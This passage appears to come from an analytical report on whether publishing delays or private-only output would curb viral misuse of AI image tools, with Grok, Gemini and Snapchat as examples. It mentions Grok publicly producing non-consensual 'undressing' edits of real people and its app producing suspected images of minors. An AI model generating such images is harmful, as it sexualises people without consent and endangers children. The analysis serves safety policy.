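The effect of a delay is also untested. If Grok had waited an hour before publishing an edited photograph of someone else, X could have asked that person for permission, or at least checked the result. A delay alone would mainly slow the trend. It might still reduce the total number of images, because interest in the undressing trend peaked within days and some users would have lost interest before seeing a result to copy. A delay would do less to limit the intruder prank, since a prankster can prepare the picture in advance.

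If an image tool shows each picture only to the person who asked for it, fewer people see the picture and copy the request. To use invented numbers, if each public picture prompted 0.9 further requests on average and each private one prompted 0.5, an original request would lead to a total of ten pictures in public but only two in private. The history of Grok is at least consistent with this idea. Its website had offered adult content since August, but the undressing trend took off in public threads on X. There is no count of the images people made privately over the same period, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.

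Keeping images private can also hide abuse without stopping it. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app produced far more explicit material than its account on X, and in January the group reported suspected images of minors from the website and app to the French authorities. The person depicted may never learn that such an image exists, and outside researchers can rarely count these images. A private tool also does not prevent a public trend when users want to publish what they make. Gemini and Snapchat showed the fake intruder images only to the users who requested them, and the pranksters then posted them on TikTok.
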